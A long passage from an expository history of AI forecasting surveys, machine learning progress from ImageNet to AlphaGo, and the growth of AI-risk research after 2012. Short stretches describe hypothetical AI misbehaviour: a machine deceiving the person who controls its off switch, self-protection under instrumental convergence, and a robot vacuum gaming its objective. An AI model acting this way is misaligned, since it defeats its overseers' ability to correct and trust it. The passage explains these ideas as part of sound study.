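In all, 170 responded, or 31%. Müller and Bostrom avoided phrases such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" because they might have put people off. They asked about HLMI, which they defined as a machine that can do most professions at least as well as a typical human. They later regretted not saying whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do. On either reading, the definition is easier to meet than the one from 2011, because a machine could do most jobs adequately and still have no scientific creativity.

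Respondents were first asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, mainly to make them think before they gave a date. Cognitive science came first with 48%, and artificial neural networks came fourth with 40%. About 18%, or some thirty people, chose "no method will ever contribute to this aim". Yet only two people answered that HLMI would never have even a 10% chance of existing. Many of the others seem to have read the first question differently than intended, perhaps taking it to mean that no single method would be enough.

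For the second question, respondents estimated dates, assuming that science continues without major disruption. The median dates were close to those in the earlier polls, although the polls used different milestones.

| Poll | Milestone | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 | Passing the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Winter Intelligence, 2011 | Replacing people in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
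| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Doing most professions as well as a typical human | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

AI Impacts also includes interviews that Alexander Kruel began with AI experts in 2011. It finds that the median date for a 10% chance fell in the 2020s or 2030s in all these surveys.

The last row leaves out everyone who ticked "never". This hardly affects the median for the 50% date, since only seven people did so. For the 90% date, 28 people ticked "never", and counting them as very late answers would push the median beyond 2075. The mean for the 50% date was 2081 because a few people chose dates centuries away.

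Most respondents expected superintelligence to follow HLMI, but doubted that it would come quickly. On the third question, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI, and a 75% chance within thirty years.

For the last question, respondents again assumed that HLMI would exist at some point, and divided 100% among five possible outcomes for its overall long-run effect on humanity. On average they gave 24% to "extremely good", 28% to "on balance good", 17% to "more or less neutral", 13% to "on balance bad" and 18% to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

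### Eighteen per cent, or seven?

The 18% is an average over groups with very different views.

| Group | Responses | Response rate | Median date for a 50% chance of HLMI | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | Mean chance of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
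| Greek AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| 100 most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 | 50% | 8% |

Weighting each group by its number of respondents gives, for the people from the conferences,

(43 × 18% + 72 × 24%) / 115 ≈ 22%,

and for the Greek researchers and most cited authors,

(26 × 6% + 29 × 8%) / 55 ≈ 7%.

The conference participants gave an existential catastrophe about three times the probability that the others did. They were 36% of the people invited but 68% of those who answered, so the published average of 18% mostly reflects their views. Weighting each group by the number of people invited would give an average of about 12%. (Weighting by the 170 people who answered gives 17% instead of 18%, perhaps because some left the question blank.) In their abstract, Müller and Bostrom put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. That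 is close to the conference participants' 36%, but the Greek researchers and the most cited authors gave it 20%.

Müller and Bostrom call this a difference between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, but they also write that the vast majority of the AGI participants do technical work. It is more accurate to say that only one group had chosen to attend a conference on general AI or its philosophy. People who already worry about powerful AI may be more likely to attend such a conference, and people who attend may hear arguments there that make them worry, but the survey cannot separate these effects.

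Different expectations about timing explain little of the gap. Respondents from the philosophy conference and the most cited authors had almost the same median date for HLMI and similar views on how likely superintelligence was to follow within thirty years, but the conference respondents gave an existential catastrophe more than twice the probability. Like the experts and superforecasters of 2022, the two groups disagreed mainly about what such machines would do. The groups were small, though. If one highly cited author had answered 100%, that answer would account for more than three of the group's eight percentage points, so the difference between 6% and 8% is not meaningful, and even the larger gaps are uncertain.

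The 18% is also easy to misread because it is a mean. If nine people answer 1% and a tenth answers 91%, the mean is 10% but the median is 1%. Müller and Bostrom did not publish medians for this question, so comparing their 18% with the 5% median from Oxford in 2008 does not show that concern had more than tripled. The Oxford question also covered only the years up to 2100 and did not assume that anyone would build such a machine. Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire did not define "existential catastrophe", and few people outside Bostrom's circle would have known that the term includes disasters short of extinction.

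### The people who did not answer

*Non-response bias* is the error that arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't. It could be large here, since 69% of the people invited did not respond. One of them was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had given a keynote at the Thessaloniki conference. He called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time, and thought that any discussion of imminent superintelligence showed "no understanding of the failure of all work in AI". If many people stayed away for the same reason, the dates are too early. The invitation may have encouraged them to stay away, because it said that Bostrom would use the results in a book called *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*.

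To check whether non-respondents held different views, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 of the most cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to take part. Three did. The two highly cited authors expected HLMI earlier than their group's average, and the person from the philosophy conference gave dates between that group's median and mean. These answers don't suggest that non-respondents expected later dates, but three people are far too few to settle the matter, as Müller and Bostrom acknowledge. They reported the comparison only for dates, so it doesn't show whether non-respondents were less worried, which is the more important question.

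The highly cited authors are the closest match to the AAAI panel, and their answers need not contradict it. An 8% chance is a "low likelihood" in ordinary speech, and the authors were assuming that HLMI would exist, which the panel was not. Their median estimate of the chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI was only 5%, which fits the panel's doubts about an intelligence explosion. But an 8% chance of existential catastrophe would be alarming in any other field of engineering, so the panel could have been very worried and still called the likelihood low.

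Leading AI researchers may also not be the best judges. Tom Dietterich, who had been on the panel, told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2014) that the people who develop jet propulsion may not be well placed to judge whether others will use it for land speed records or for bombers. He argued that questions of AI safety likewise need people from other fields.

In 2013 the two sides appeared together on a panel at the IJCAI conference called "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?", chaired by Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The speakers included Henry Kautz, a recent president of AAAI; Thrun, who had been at Asilomar; and Sandberg, from the Future of Humanity Institute. Another speaker, Bryson (2013), in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, remembered about 45 minutes of discussion as "intense but cordial".

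## How fast did machine learning advance between 2007 and 2017, and did researchers expect it?

The AAAI panel of 2009 saw no emergency, partly because progress in AI was gradual and somewhat disappointing. Within seven years, programs matched people at labelling photographs and beat one of the world's best players at Go, a board game that had frustrated programmers for decades. One engineer had predicted the Go result to within about a year, while the developer of a leading Go program was off by about eight years. Machine learning researchers made a larger set of forecasts in 2016 and were about right on the overall pace. They overestimated progress in robotics and game-playing programs, and underestimated it in programs that write text or do mathematics.

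### How a neural network learns

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a *weight*, adds up the results and passes on the total, usually only if it is positive. In a network that labels photographs, the first layer receives the brightness of every pixel and the last layer produces a score for every possible label. The weights start out random, so the first scores are nonsense. To train the network, a programmer shows it a photograph with a known label, measures how wrong the scores are, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

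new *w* = *w* − *η* × (d*E* / d*w*),

where *E* is the error, d*E*/d*w* is the slope of the error as the weight changes, and *η* is a small step size.

For example, a network with a single weight, *w* = 0.5, might be trained to turn an input of 2 into an output of 3. It initially produces 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, so a larger weight will reduce the error. With a step size of 0.05, the weight rises to 0.9, the output rises to 1.8, and the error falls to 1.44. A second step reduces the error to about 0.52. Training a large network repeats this for millions of weights and millions of photographs. *Backpropagation* makes this practical by working backwards from the last layer to calculate the slope for every weight in one pass.

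Neural networks were already decades old in 2007. In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that simple ones go back to the late 1950s, and that backpropagation revived interest in them by letting researchers train networks with several layers. He gives the example of a network that learned from sonar signals to distinguish submarines, mines and sea life more accurately than human experts, without anyone first working out how to define the categories.

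The main change by 2012 was in scale. The web supplied millions of images, and researchers could pay people online to label them. Graphics processors, chips designed to draw video games, could do thousands of a neural network's multiplications at once. Together these made it practical to train much larger networks with many layers, an approach called deep learning.

### Labelling photographs

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million images that people labelled by hand, in over 20,000 categories. From 2010 its creators ran an annual competition on a part of it, with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. A program could suggest five labels for each test photograph, and its *top-5 error* was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook account, gives these winning results:

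| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | A program without deep learning | 28.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

AlexNet was a deep network trained on graphics processors, and every later winner in the table was a deep network too. The competition's own paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), notes that the categories changed between 2010 and 2012, but it treats the years as comparable because the size of the task stayed the same. Its figures cover only programs trained on the images supplied. (The 15.3% often quoted for AlexNet belongs to a version that also learned from extra images.)

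In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error of 4.94%, against 5.1% for a person who had practised on the task, and claimed the first published win over humans in this competition. The human figure is based on about 77 mistakes in a sample of 1,500 photographs, which gives it a margin of error of roughly one percentage point either way, so a gap of 0.16 points is a tie. ResNet's 3.57% later that year was a clearer win, but the test was a peculiar one, in which many of the human errors came from confusing similar things, such as the 120 breeds of dog among the categories, or from not knowing that a category existed. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* warned that its result did not mean that machines were better than people at recognising objects in general.

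Even so, object recognition had been one of the hardest problems in AI. Bostrom quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's remark that AI could do nearly everything that requires thinking, but failed at most of what people and animals do without thinking. Labelling photographs is in the second group. The successful method had also ranked only fourth when Müller and Bostrom asked experts which approaches might lead to human-level AI.

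### Computing power

In 2018 the AI company OpenAI published a measurement of how much computation the largest training runs had used since 2012. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* gives the doubling time as 3.5 months, or about a tenfold increase every year. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* gives 3.4 months, compared with two years before 2012, which was roughly the pace at which chips improved.

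Computation that doubles every two years grows about sixfold in five years, while computation that doubles every 3.5 months grows about 145,000-fold. Later estimates of the doubling time, based on more systems, have tended to be nearer six months, which would mean a thousandfold increase over the same period. The 3.5-month figure may therefore greatly exaggerate the growth, but even doubling every six months is far faster than the earlier trend.

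Better chips account for only a small part of this growth. According to AI Impacts, the cost of a given amount of computation fell tenfold every four to twelve years, or by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8 a year. If the largest runs used ten times as much computation each year, spending on them must have grown between five and eight times a year. Spending could not keep growing that fast. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* calculates that, with no improvement in hardware, a single system would have cost between $10 billion and $100 billion by 2024 if the trend had continued. While the trend lasted, anyone forecasting AI had to guess how much companies would spend, as well as how chips and algorithms would improve.

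### From Atari to Go

DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, became known for a program that learned to play old Atari video games. It published the first results in 2013 and a fuller version in 2015. The program received the screen's raw pixels and learned by *reinforcement learning*: it tried actions and adjusted its weights to favour those that led to higher scores. DeepMind did not give it the rules or a separate strategy for each game.

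Press reports tended to overstate the result. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues note in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) that the program outperformed professional game testers on 47% of the games, after hundreds of hours of play. It struggled with games such as *Frostbite*, which require planning a series of smaller goals. But progress continued quickly. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (March 2016), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage put the median score across the games well above the human level and the mean at about six times that level, because programs could do extraordinarily well at a few games. He observed that Atari programs had been roughly equal to people only very briefly, around 2014 and 2015, before surpassing them.

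Go was harder for computers than chess. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) explain in *Go-bot, go* why the methods that had worked for chess failed for Go. A chess program lists the possible moves, the replies and the replies to those, then judges the resulting positions by counting pieces and noting where they stand. A chess player has about 40 possible moves, while a Go player can have more than 250. Worse, there is no simple way to count who is ahead in Go, because a group of stones that looks safe may be captured fifty moves later.

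From about 2005, programmers avoided this difficulty with *Monte Carlo tree search*. The program plays many random games from each candidate move and counts the wins. If random play leads to victory 73% of the time after move A and 54% after move B, the program prefers A and explores it further. In 2009, Schaeffer and colleagues' program Fuego beat one of the world's top players on a small 9-by-9 board. On the full board, the best programs in 2014 still played only like very strong amateurs, and progress had slowed. According to University of Alberta slides (2017), programmers before AlphaGo considered it hopeless to judge positions by building in knowledge of the game.

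DeepMind's AlphaGo combined tree search with neural networks that suggested moves and judged positions. According to Google's *AlphaGo*, the networks first learned from 30 million moves in games between human experts, until they could predict the human move 57% of the time (the previous record was 44%). They then played thousands of games against each other and improved by reinforcement learning. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, a result that Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced in *AlphaGo* the following January. Fan Hui won two of five faster, informal games. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. AI Impacts records that AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie, then ranked first, in May 2017.

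Brundage argued before the Lee Sedol match that people should be slightly less astonished than they were, because much of AlphaGo's strength came from hardware. On 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, it was only slightly better than earlier programs. The largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. In Elo ratings, a common measure of playing strength, the versions of AlphaGo ranged from about 2,200 to well over 3,000. The expected score of a player who is *d* points ahead is

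1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

so a lead of 800 points means winning about 99% of games. More hardware alone had turned an amateur into a professional. DeepMind had also put 15 to 20 people on the project, far more than any earlier Go program had.

Brundage added that nobody could tell how much of AlphaGo's strength came from the human games it had studied until DeepMind trained a version without them. DeepMind did this in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and learned entirely by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee.

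### Who expected a program to win at Go?

Forecasts of when a program like AlphaGo would arrive had varied more than the usual account in early 2016 suggested. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* and CNRS News' *Human vs Machine* both repeated that account, which was that AlphaGo had arrived a decade early.

| Made in | By | Forecast of the wait | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
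| 1997 | An article in the New York Times | Perhaps 100 years or longer | 2097 or later |
| 2007 | Feng-Hsiung Hsu, chief engineer of the chess computer Deep Blue | Within ten years | By 2017 |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer | Four years | 2015 |
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom | About a decade | About 2022 to 2024 |
| 2014 | Rémi Coulom, author of the Go program Crazy Stone | "Maybe ten years" | About 2024 |
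| 2015 | Michael Bowling, who worked on computer poker | At most five years | By 2020 |

Wei's *Notch one more for computers* quotes the New York Times forecast, which appeared two months after Deep Blue beat the world chess champion and is the only one in the table that missed by generations. Brundage collected the forecasts by Yamashita and Bowling. Schaeffer and colleagues, who knew the subject as well as anyone, wrote in 2014 only that programs would "eventually" match the best players.

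Hsu predicted the right date but the wrong method. He expected a machine to win by the kind of exhaustive search that Deep Blue had used for chess, and he doubted that Monte Carlo methods would contribute much. A correct date is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster understood the problem. Yamashita simply extended the trend in the strength of Go programs and was off by one year. Bostrom also extended a trend, an improvement of about one amateur rank a year, but his date was several years too late.

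Coulom gave his estimate in the spring of 2014, before there was much evidence about deep learning and Go, and said at the time that he did not like making predictions. That December, Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey published a network that had learned from professional games and beat an older program, GNU Go, in 86% of games without searching ahead. The same month, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, MIT Technology Review ran a headline saying that neural networks looked set to thrash the best human players. Bowling made his shorter forecast the following year. Readers who followed the research closely therefore had about a year's warning.

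Some forecasters also left out money. Brundage reports that at a gathering of game AI experts about a year before AlphaGo, people generally agreed that Google or another large company could speed up progress if it made a concerted effort. Forecasters could not predict when that would happen from a trend based on one or two programmers with modest computers. He also pointed out that nobody had systematically polled experts on Go, so the claim that "experts" expected another decade rested on a few quotations.

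### How accurate were the forecasts made in 2016?

A better test is Grace and colleagues' survey of machine learning researchers, conducted in May and June 2016, soon after the Lee Sedol match. In it, 67% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their career, and 10% said the first half. The median career was six years, so the comparison is mainly between the years just before and just after AlexNet. But researchers may tend to give this answer whenever they are asked, since 56% gave it in 2022 and 60% in 2023.

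The researchers also forecast when 32 specific tasks would become feasible for AI. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year, should it choose to. They expected 20 of the 32 to become feasible within ten years, by mid-2026. Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, checked the forecasts in February 2023. He judged that AI had achieved ten of the tasks, with a plausible range of seven to fifteen, and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine by then.

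He also gave them a *Brier score*, which is the average of

(*p* − *o*)²

over all the forecasts, where *p* is the probability given to an event and *o* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored about 0.27 if all their waits had been half as long again, and 0.29 if the waits had been shorter by the same factor. Levermore concluded that they had been fairly accurate.

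They were accurate mainly about the total. Suppose that someone knew only that about nine of the 32 tasks should be done by 2023, and gave every task the same probability of 28%. With ten successes and 22 failures, that person would score

(10 × 0.72² + 22 × 0.28²) / 32 ≈ 0.22,

which is almost as good. The researchers' views on which tasks would come first therefore added very little, although Levermore's method of rounding their probabilities down probably hurt their score somewhat. He found that AI had advanced faster than they expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics.

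Six of the tasks show how mixed the record is. The waits are medians, counted from mid-2016.

| Task | Median wait | Date implied | Achieved by February 2023, according to Levermore? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 years | Around the start of 2020 | Yes |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing shop employee | 5.6 years | Around the start of 2022 | No |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 6 years | Mid-2022 | No |
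| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 9.6 years | Early 2026 | No |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 33.8 years | About 2050 | No |
| Routinely prove new theorems fit for top journals | 43.4 years | About 2060 | No |

The poker forecast was very good. In early 2016, Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Just Mastered Go, But One Game Still Gives AI Trouble* predicted that computers would struggle for a while to win a World Series of Poker bracelet, because players hide their cards and a full table seats ten. The program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, about three years after the survey.

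The researchers were too optimistic about laundry. Companies have since shown robots folding clothes, but the task also requires the speed and quality of a shop employee, and no robot had publicly managed that by the forecast date. StarCraft was harder to judge. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's top league in 2019 but did not show that it could beat the very best players, and Levermore changed his verdict on this task within days of publishing it. The researchers' median forecast for the phone game *Angry Birds* was just three years, but no program had met that target by 2023. The reason may be laboratories' lack of interest more than the difficulty of the task. The question was about what they could have done if they had tried, but Levermore could count only what they had achieved in public, and few had much reason to spend millions on *Angry Birds*.

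Levermore's verdict on the essay is out of date, because he gave it a month before OpenAI released GPT-4. Language models have improved so much since then that few people would now deny that they can write a good school essay, so the researchers' forecast was probably two or three years too late. The size of the error depends partly on how the question was asked. Researchers who named the year when the chance of success would reach 50% gave a median of seven years, or 2023. Grace and colleagues' figure of 9.6 years also includes researchers who were given a year and estimated the chance of success by then. Asking the question that second way often led to later dates, which is another framing effect.

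The researchers' forecasts seem least accurate for mathematics. They implied a date of 2050 for the Putnam, a contest for university students whose problems have known solutions. AI achieved gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the nearest equivalent for school pupils, in 2025. The two contests differ, but not by enough to make 2050 a sensible forecast now. The forecast of about 2060 for publishable theorems is hard to defend for the same reason, although that task also requires a machine to decide which theorems are worth proving.

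Later surveys repeated many of these questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that, of the forecasts for 18 tasks from the 2016 survey, 15 had moved later and three earlier. This is partly because the surveys kept tasks that AI could already do and fitted the answers to a curve that covers only the future, so even those tasks received a future date. The change between 2022 and 2023 is more informative, because the method was the same and only about a year had passed. Forecasts for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier, and the average date moved one year earlier. If progress had matched the researchers' expectations, the average date should have stayed about the same.

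## How did the concern reach well-known scientists, funders and laboratories after 2012?

In early 2012, the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute were still the main organisations studying how AI might cause human extinction. By the end of 2016, Cambridge and Berkeley had their own centres, founders of two leading AI laboratories had called the danger serious, and the presidents of two major AI organisations had accepted grants for safety research. A few people and donors drove most of this change. More AI researchers joined once they could work on safety without having to agree that extinction was likely.

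### A centre at Cambridge

In the summer of 2011, the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype. Tallinn had read Yudkowsky's essays and was spending much of his time on the dangers of AI. Price recalls in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013) that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price was about to take up a chair at Cambridge, and he introduced Tallinn to Martin Rees, whom he already knew there. In November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced that the three were proposing a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which would cover biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change as well as AI.

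Price wanted the subject to be academically respectable. He accepted that it could sound like science fiction, but argued that if the risks were real, scholars would add to the danger by ignoring them for that reason.

He had not seen a strong case for being as pessimistic about AI as Tallinn was, and he claimed no great expertise. He argued that the human brain is limited because it has to fit through a birth canal and run on a modest supply of food. Machines have no such limits, so he saw no reason why human intelligence should be the highest possible. He asked those who thought machines would never reach it which step between our fish ancestors and us biology could take but no machine could. He also thought it irrelevant whether a machine could write philosophy or appreciate beauty, because an automated furniture factory could do neither and still take over resources that people need to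 survive.

This argument supports the claim that such machines are possible, but it doesn't show when they might arrive or how likely they would be to do harm. Price drew a suitably modest conclusion, repeating Tallinn's comparison with a seat belt, which is worth wearing even if a crash is unlikely.

The announcement came before the centre had premises or long-term funding. *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, a post from the following year, reports that Tallinn's seed money was paying for the centre's first lectures, workshops and grant applications, and that a member of the Future of Humanity Institute would manage the centre part-time. At first, therefore, CSER contributed mainly by recruiting famous people. Stephen Hawking, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers joined its board of advisers. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla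 and SpaceX, had also joined by 2015.

### Russell, Horvitz and DeepMind

None of CSER's founders was an AI researcher, so Stuart Russell's turn to the subject was important. Russell and Peter Norvig had written the standard textbook on AI, and in its first edition, in 1995, they had already asked what would happen if the field succeeded. From about 2013 Russell argued publicly that nobody had a good answer. AI researchers had defined success as building machines that achieve whatever objective people give them. If the objective leaves out something that people care about, a more capable machine will do more damage. Russell often compares this to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that this included his food.

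In early 2014 Eric Horvitz, who had convened the AAAI panel in 2008, proposed that Stanford University run a hundred-year study of the effects of AI, and Stanford accepted that June. A standing committee would recruit a new panel every five years to report on the state of the field. Loss of control was one of 18 topics Horvitz listed in his founding memo, along with privacy, law, warfare and the psychology of people who live with smart machines.

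Horvitz expected that slow adoption of useful AI, for example in hospitals, would continue to do more harm than the problems that worried others. He also warned that premature anxiety might hold back important research. But he thought fears of losing control deserved study even if they proved unwarranted, since research could show the feared outcomes were infeasible or find ways to prevent them. The 2009 panel had advised researchers to reassure the public, so his view was a small step towards treating the question as open. The programme's first panel, in 2016, saw no imminent threat to humanity.

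The concern was present at DeepMind, one of the leading laboratories, before any of these projects began. Shane Legg, one of its three founders, told Alexander Kruel in 2011 that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century, slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders asked it to set up an ethics board, according to press reports at the time.

### *Superintelligence*

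Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which came out in July 2014, was the fullest statement of the argument so far. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) calls it by far the best work on the subject and notes that earlier discussion of long-term AI risk had appeared mostly in conference papers, edited collections and journalists' books.

Bostrom argues that machines could greatly surpass people, since a program can be copied, edited and run on ever more memory and faster processors. According to his *orthogonality thesis*, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a machine as clever as Einstein could have counting blades of grass as its only goal. His *instrumental convergence thesis* is a more general version of Omohundro's argument that machines with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves and gather resources. Together,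 the two theses imply that a superintelligence will not be safe by default and that its builders must choose its goals with great care. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, gave the example of an AI that is told to keep people safe and happy and responds by sealing everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

How much time people would have to correct a mistake depends on the speed of the change. Bostrom treats this as a ratio:

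rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

*Optimisation power* is the skilled effort put into improving the machine, and *recalcitrance* is how hard the machine is to improve. At first people supply the effort. At what Bostrom calls the *crossover point*, the machine begins to contribute more to its own improvement than its developers do, so every gain increases the effort available for the next one.

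Suppose a machine starts at level 1 and at first gains 0.1 of a level each month. How long it takes to reach level 10 depends on how effort and difficulty change along the way.

| Effort | Difficulty | Time to reach level 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, because people do all the work | Constant | 7.5 years |
| Rises in proportion to the machine's level | Constant | 23 months |
| Rises in proportion to the machine's level | Falls in proportion as the level rises | 9 months |
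| Rises in proportion to the machine's level | Multiplies by about 2.7 with every level gained | About 760 years |

An intelligence explosion follows from some assumptions about how difficulty changes and is impossible under others. Nobody had measured how difficulty changes, so the equation gave little evidence about whether an explosion would happen.

Brundage reports three objections of this kind. The deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, who has since become one of the best-known scientists to warn about AI, suggested that research might stall because of "exponentially growing complexities", as in the last row of the table. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is many separate skills with no single place to improve it, so one project was unlikely to get ahead of the rest of the world. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, questioned how much effort matters, because she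 found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it progress much faster.

The longest of the early criticisms by an AI researcher came from Ernest Davis of New York University. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) praised the opening chapters of Bostrom's book as the best survey he had seen of the possible routes to superhuman intelligence, but found serious flaws in the rest. He thought Bostrom had no good reason to treat intelligence as a single quantity. He argued that running a program ten times faster only saves time, because the slower machine can eventually do everything the faster one can. He also argued that more intelligence does not always bring more power, since an elephant has a much bigger brain than a mouse but does not rule over mice.

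Davis also disagreed that it would be especially hard to give a machine acceptable values. He argued that a machine clever enough to manipulate people would need to understand their morality, and he did not see why it would then be difficult to make the machine follow that morality. He proposed choosing a group of admirable people, all dead so that the machine could not manipulate them, and telling the machine to do nothing that most of them would seriously have disapproved of. He also suggested that builders could add an off switch deep inside the machine that it could not interfere with.

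The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, answered him in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015). Davis was probably right that machines would learn to understand human morality, since current language models can usually tell what people would disapprove of. But a machine could understand morality without reliably acting on it, as a con artist does, and the orthogonality thesis concerns only how the machine acts. The hidden switch also has a weakness, because a machine that cannot reach it can still try to persuade or deceive the person who controls it.

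Davis nevertheless agreed that a general AI could be dangerous. He had no objection to rules that would stop research far short of human intelligence, a much stronger measure than anything the book's admirers were then asking for.

The book reached an unusually wide audience for a work of academic philosophy. The Financial Times reports that it became a New York Times bestseller and that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates strongly recommended it. The same article quotes an anonymous Oxford academic who would not have put runaway superintelligence among the ten greatest threats to humanity. Some AI researchers complained on social media that inviting Bostrom to speak gave him credibility he did not deserve. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, also rejected Bostrom's argument but thought it worth examining in good faith.

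*Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017) presents the warnings of Musk and Gates as a response to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The book may well have influenced both men, who recommended it publicly. But it cannot have been the only cause of the concern, because Hawking, Russell and two physicists had published a newspaper article on the same danger two months before the book came out.

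### Puerto Rico, January 2015

One of those physicists was Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 2014 he, Tallinn and several others founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in Boston, which at first had only volunteers. Its first large event was a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organisers admitted no journalists, and nobody could share another person's statements without permission.

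Earlier meetings had mostly drawn either people who worried about AI or people who built it. Few lecturers at the Oxford conference of 2008 worked on AI, and nobody on the AAAI panel came from the institutes that studied extinction. In Puerto Rico the two groups spent three days together. The caption to the group photograph in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) names 79 people. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Vinge and Sandberg attended, as did four members of the AAAI panel (Selman, Mitchell, Boden and Dietterich). All three of DeepMind's founders also came, along with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Ilya Sutskever, who had helped to build AlexNet.

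The choice of organisers probably helped to attract AI researchers, who would have seen the invitation as coming from colleagues. Nine of the 11 members of the scientific committee came from AI research or AI companies, including Russell, Norvig, Horvitz and Selman.

The programme covered extinction alongside subjects such as unemployment and liability for deaths caused by self-driving cars. It began with a morning of overview talks, followed by three-hour sessions on the economy, human-level AI, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. Participants had afternoons free for discussions on the beach. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke in the session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?"

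Selman used this session to describe how opinion had changed since the AAAI panel. He attributed the change mainly to machines starting to see and hear. For decades researchers had written programs that could plan and reason, assuming that something else would describe the surroundings to them. Perception now worked well enough to connect those programs to the world. Selman added that much remained unsolved, including common sense. Given a sentence saying that a large ball crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", a program of the time did not know that "it" meant the table, which is obvious to a person.

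He saw no consensus on what to do. Biologists had found it easier to agree at Asilomar in 1975, he explained, because their experiments posed an immediate risk to the people who carried them out, and sealed laboratories removed much of that risk. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but they could hardly ban face recognition or autonomous control, which have many other uses. Selman thought it more promising to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or a second program to monitor it.

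Pressenza, a news agency, reports that most AI researchers at the meeting guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060. These researchers had accepted an invitation to discuss the subject, so they were no more representative than the conference audiences in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

### A research agenda that did not require belief

The participants also contributed to a list of research topics, which accompanied an open letter calling for AI that is "robust and beneficial". The published version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), divides the technical work into four parts. *Verification* means proving that a system meets its formal requirements, and *validity* means making sure that those requirements are the right ones. *Security* means protecting the system from attackers, and *control* means ensuring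 that people can still correct it once it is running.

A robot vacuum cleaner shows the difference between the first two. If its requirement is to collect as much dirt as possible, it can do best by emptying its container onto the floor and collecting the same dirt again. The robot would pass verification because it meets its requirement. The mistake is rewarding the robot for collecting dirt instead of for leaving the floor clean.

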